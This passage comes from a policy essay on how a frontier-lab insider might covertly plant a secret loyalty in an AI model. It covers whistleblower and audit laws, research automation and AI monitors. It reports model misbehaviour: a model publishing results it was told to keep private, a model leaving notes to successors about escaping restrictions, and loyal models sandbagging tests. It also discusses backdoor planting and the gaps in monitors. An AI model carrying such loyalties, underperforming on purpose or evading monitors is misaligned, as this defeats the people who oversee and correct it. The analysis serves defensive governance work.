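SB 53 also has special protections for whistleblowers, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a safety tester but not a data engineer who noticed strange examples. Covered employees can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If the company then treats them badly and they show that the report contributed, it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

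Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, but that person's close colleagues may still see it.

Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the state's protections exclude contractors and cover only reports of law-breaking. Frontier companies often use contractors to test their models, so some of the people best placed to notice a hidden loyalty may have the least protection.

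Illinois copied much of this and added outside audits. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law includes whistleblower protections like California's. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. A thorough auditor could therefore ask who can override those controls.

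The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Illinois Senate, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. It bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. It's unclear whether a separate consulting contract, like Arthur Andersen's with Enron, would count as a financial interest.

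The company can redact the audit report before anyone outside sees it, for example to protect trade secrets or security. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. An executive could therefore influence what the state learns about his own conduct, although the company must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years after that. Penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations.

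A draft federal bill would go further by having the government license and oversee the auditors. Developers would still hire them, but an auditor that ignored an executive's misconduct could presumably lose its license.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter agree to protect those models against insiders, including through background checks on people who might be able to read or alter unreleased weights. These measures cover some covert changes, but a background check will do little to restrain a sitting chief executive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused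 to sign.

The accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House on 29 September 2026 has less force. The accord, described in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Such checks could restrain an executive, but no court can enforce them, and a company could comply without ever looking for a secret loyalty.

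Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise is binding. OpenAI's November agreements with outside testers are firmer, and they give the testers access to much of what Forethought says an auditor needs to find a secret loyalty. The testers could look for one, but they may focus on other dangers unless somebody asks them to check whom the model serves.

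## How automated AI research changes the number

An executive who wants a covert change still needs staff to make it, and any of them might ask what it is for. If AI systems can do the same research, the company may no longer need those staff, and it would then lose this safeguard.

### Forethought's argument

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how this could happen. AI systems become able to do research and engineering that once took many employees, and competition pushes companies to use them. As people leave or move to other work, fewer of them see how the company makes each new model. The remaining leaders direct the AI workforce, and one of them could tell it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model then helps build its successor and can pass the loyalty on, until loyal systems reach powerful institutions such as the armed forces.

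The AI workforce doesn't have to be secretly loyal at the start. In one of Forethought's examples, a company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, after managers reject further ethical limits as bad for productivity. Forethought thinks that planting a loyalty may not be illegal in itself, so these obedient engineers might do it when asked. (Banerjee and Aarne think American computer-crime law would probably cover it.)

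Some of this has begun, but the steps that would let one person act alone are still forecasts.

| Step | Observed by November 2026 | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over the work | AI writes most of Anthropic's code, under human direction | AI does all the research without people |
| Fewer people see each change | Human reviewers comment less on code, at least in the companies and public projects studied | Nobody on the staff understands how a model came about |
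| A leader directs the systems that remain | Managers at Anthropic submit twice as many code changes as before | One executive runs the research alone |
| One generation influences the next | Models help to write and test their successors | A secret loyalty passes from model to model |

The evidence is weakest for leaders. The figure for managers comes from an Anthropic study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* A manager who can do an engineer's work with AI doesn't have to explain the work to an engineer, but replacing a research department would take much more.

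### The judgement of April 2025

In April 2025, Forethought judged that planting a secret loyalty unnoticed would be very difficult, partly because of the amount of technical work involved. That work now looks like less of an obstacle. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents, and in 2026 Lamerton and Roger built narrow secret loyalties into open models. But neither group had to hide its work from colleagues.

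Evidence on whether people would notice is mixed. Users quickly spotted Grok's unauthorised instructions, and an auditor identified all three of Anthropic's overt saboteurs, but auditors did much worse when a model's builders tried to hide what they had done. The 2025 judgement therefore now looks too reassuring for a narrow loyalty. It may still hold for a broad loyalty in a leading company's model, where nobody has publicly shown that the training would work.

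### How much of the research AI does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which puts Claude's share of the company's merged code (code accepted into its shared software) at over 80 per cent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Pistillo and colleagues later gave a figure of over 90 per cent. Both figures show who wrote the code, but not who asked for it, whether anyone read it, or how much of it affected a model's behaviour.

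In September the company introduced a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

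By August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic says Claude was not fully autonomous on any measured subset of the work, but this gives limited reassurance about covert changes, because the one person supervising a task might be the plotter.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. The rise since February is too large for moderate rating errors to erase, but a change in how staff record their work might account for some of it.

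OpenAI's main claim is harder to compare. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

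All these figures come from the companies. The newest outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. After spending about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the estimate covers well-specified tasks and that progress on messier work may be slower.

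In August, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR measured how quickly the models were improving rather than how quickly the research was going, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

Readers can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and noted its finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Diario Popular similarly reports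 that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants.

None of these measures counts the people who must approve a change. If a company required three people to sign off on each change, the minimum group would still be three even if AI wrote all the code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that embedded outside evaluators will monitor metrics like the company's own. They could also track the average number of people who have read and understood a change before it reaches an official model, which bears directly on covert changes.

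### A helpful-only model as accomplice

A human accomplice can contribute labour, skill and permissions, and a helpful-only model can supply the first two. The model rarely refuses requests, and it has no career to protect or friends to confide in.

Automation matters most for recruitment. In the earlier example, where one in five people approached would report the plot, a plotter had a 41 per cent chance of recruiting four others without being reported. If AI could do the work of three of them, he would need to approach only one person, someone whose approval the company's systems required, and his chance would rise to 80 per cent.

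Companies can't easily get rid of helpful-only models, because staff use them to measure dangerous abilities. Forethought suggests that companies could log and monitor all use of them, or require several people's permission for access. It also raises the option of not training them. But researchers often fine-tune models in their ordinary work, and any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules, so banning official helpful-only versions wouldn't keep such models from being made.

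Limiting who can use a powerful model, like limiting access to its weights, reduces the number of people who could misuse it. But if only a few executives keep access, nobody else has an equally capable model to check their work with. Forethought therefore wants companies to share their best research models with several internal teams and with outside auditors, and to prevent any one team from having much better models or much more computing power than the rest.

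Current models would also be unreliable help in a covert plot because they might not keep it secret. Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its test results private but posted them on a public website.

### AI as a witness

The same systems could make a covert change harder. A company can train its models to refuse to help plant a loyalty, and have other models review every proposed change and look for suspicious requests. Forethought also proposes setting up AI systems to alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup.

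Monitoring what people ask AI to do may be especially useful. Someone who has AI do the work must first tell it what to do, usually in ordinary language, and a reviewer may understand that request much more easily than the thousands of lines of code that follow. A person who does the same work by hand may leave no such statement of purpose.

Refusals are harder to get right because honest researchers make similar requests. A model that refused every request to plant a hidden behaviour would also block defensive research such as AuditBench. Forethought suggests allowing this research by default but logging it, and later comparing each request with the person's official duties. A company could instead have the model require approval from several people, and from more people for projects that use more computing power.

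A refusal is also of little use unless someone hears about it. A human colleague who refuses to join a plot will probably remember being asked, but a model may have no memory of the request once the session ends, so the company has to keep a record and send it to someone who isn't involved.

### Who controls the monitors

Anthropic's monitoring shows how much of this work AI already does. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checks every action by the company's research and engineering agents before it goes ahead. In August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person.

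These figures show broad coverage, but not how well the monitors would catch a disloyal employee. Anthropic designed the later checks to catch immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across many agents. An agent that faithfully carries out a disloyal employee's instructions might appear to be working properly. People see only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so they depend on the software to rank a covert change among the most serious cases.

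A monitor's instructions need the same protection as an AI code reviewer's. A company should also send some of the monitor's alerts outside the management chain. If every alert about the chief executive's requests goes to the chief executive, the monitor doesn't increase the number of people he has to deceive or recruit.

One compromised model could also weaken several checks at once if the company uses it for all of them. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer examines all proposed code changes at Anthropic, where Claude also writes most of the code. People still review code there, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the constraint on the company's output, which gives Anthropic a reason to rely more on automated review.

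Suppose a company uses AI to review code, monitor agents and grade safety tests, and each model has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance that all three jobs are compromised is one in a hundred if one model does them all, and one in a million if three unrelated models do them. Real models are never completely unrelated, so the benefit of using three would be smaller.

### From one model to the next

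Today's models already influence their successors by writing training software, generating examples and helping to grade the results. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. It also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about escaping the company's restrictions. This is some evidence that a model can try to influence later versions, though leaving notes is much cruder than changing what a successor learns.

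The goblin episode is better evidence that a trait can spread through training, since the habit affected several generations of OpenAI's models without anyone intending it. But a secret loyalty would also have to stay hidden and keep serving the same person. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated one passing through several generations of production models.

Each new generation is another chance for the loyalty to fail. If it had a 70 per cent chance of surviving each generation, it would have only a 17 per cent chance of surviving five. At 95 per cent per generation, the chance would be 77 per cent. More capable automated researchers might raise these odds, but they might also give defenders better tests.

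Success would remove one of the main risks of a long plot, because the plotters would no longer have to recruit someone to get the loyalty into each new model. In the earlier example, that would cut the exposure risk over five years from 25 person-years to 15. Forethought also warns that a leader could instruct a loyal model to underperform on tests so that outsiders would underestimate its abilities.

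Faster progress could help either the insiders or the company. If the company replaces its models twice as often, colleagues and testers have half as long to examine each one, but the loyalty also has to survive twice as many rounds of training. The company could improve its chances of detecting the loyalty by having an older model, from before the suspected change, help people check the new one.

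### Twelve people and their replacements

Suppose another invented team of twelve works on a single model. It has a head, four researchers, three reviewers, three testers and a release engineer. The servers accept a change only if a researcher, a reviewer, a tester and the release engineer all sign it, and nobody can bypass this requirement. Covertly changing the model's loyalties would therefore take at least four people. The head can't sign anything, though he may be able to persuade or order others to.

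Now AI agents take over the team's work. In one version, they write, review, test and install every change on the head's instructions, and the other eleven people leave. The agents still produce four signatures, but the head controls all four, so the minimum group is one person.

In the other version, one reviewer and the release engineer stay. The servers reject any change without both their signatures, the agents can't sign for them, and the head can't dismiss them. The minimum group is then three, because the head, who directs the agents, needs both of them to approve the result.

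The number of potential witnesses falls in both versions. Suppose a lone plotter tries to deceive all their colleagues, and each colleague has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing the covert change and reporting it to somebody who acts.

| Arrangement | Minimum group | Colleagues who might notice | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve people do the work | 4 | 11 | 43% |
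| AI does the work; two people approve it independently | 3 | 2 | 10% |
| AI does the work; no independent human approval | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Keeping the two approvers preserves most of the minimum group but loses most of the team's chance of noticing the change. To bring that chance back to 43 per cent, each approver would need about a 25 per cent chance of catching the change, five times the previous figure. That may be achievable if checking becomes their whole job and they have time to run their own tests. If they only read summaries from agents that the head controls, they will probably approve the change in good faith, and the head will be the only person who has to know about it.

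The table doesn't count AI agents as witnesses. If the agents had an even chance of recognising what the head was asking for and reporting it, the chance of a report in the last row would rise from zero to 50 per cent. The report would have to go to the board, an outside evaluator or a regulator, because the head would be the only person left on the team.
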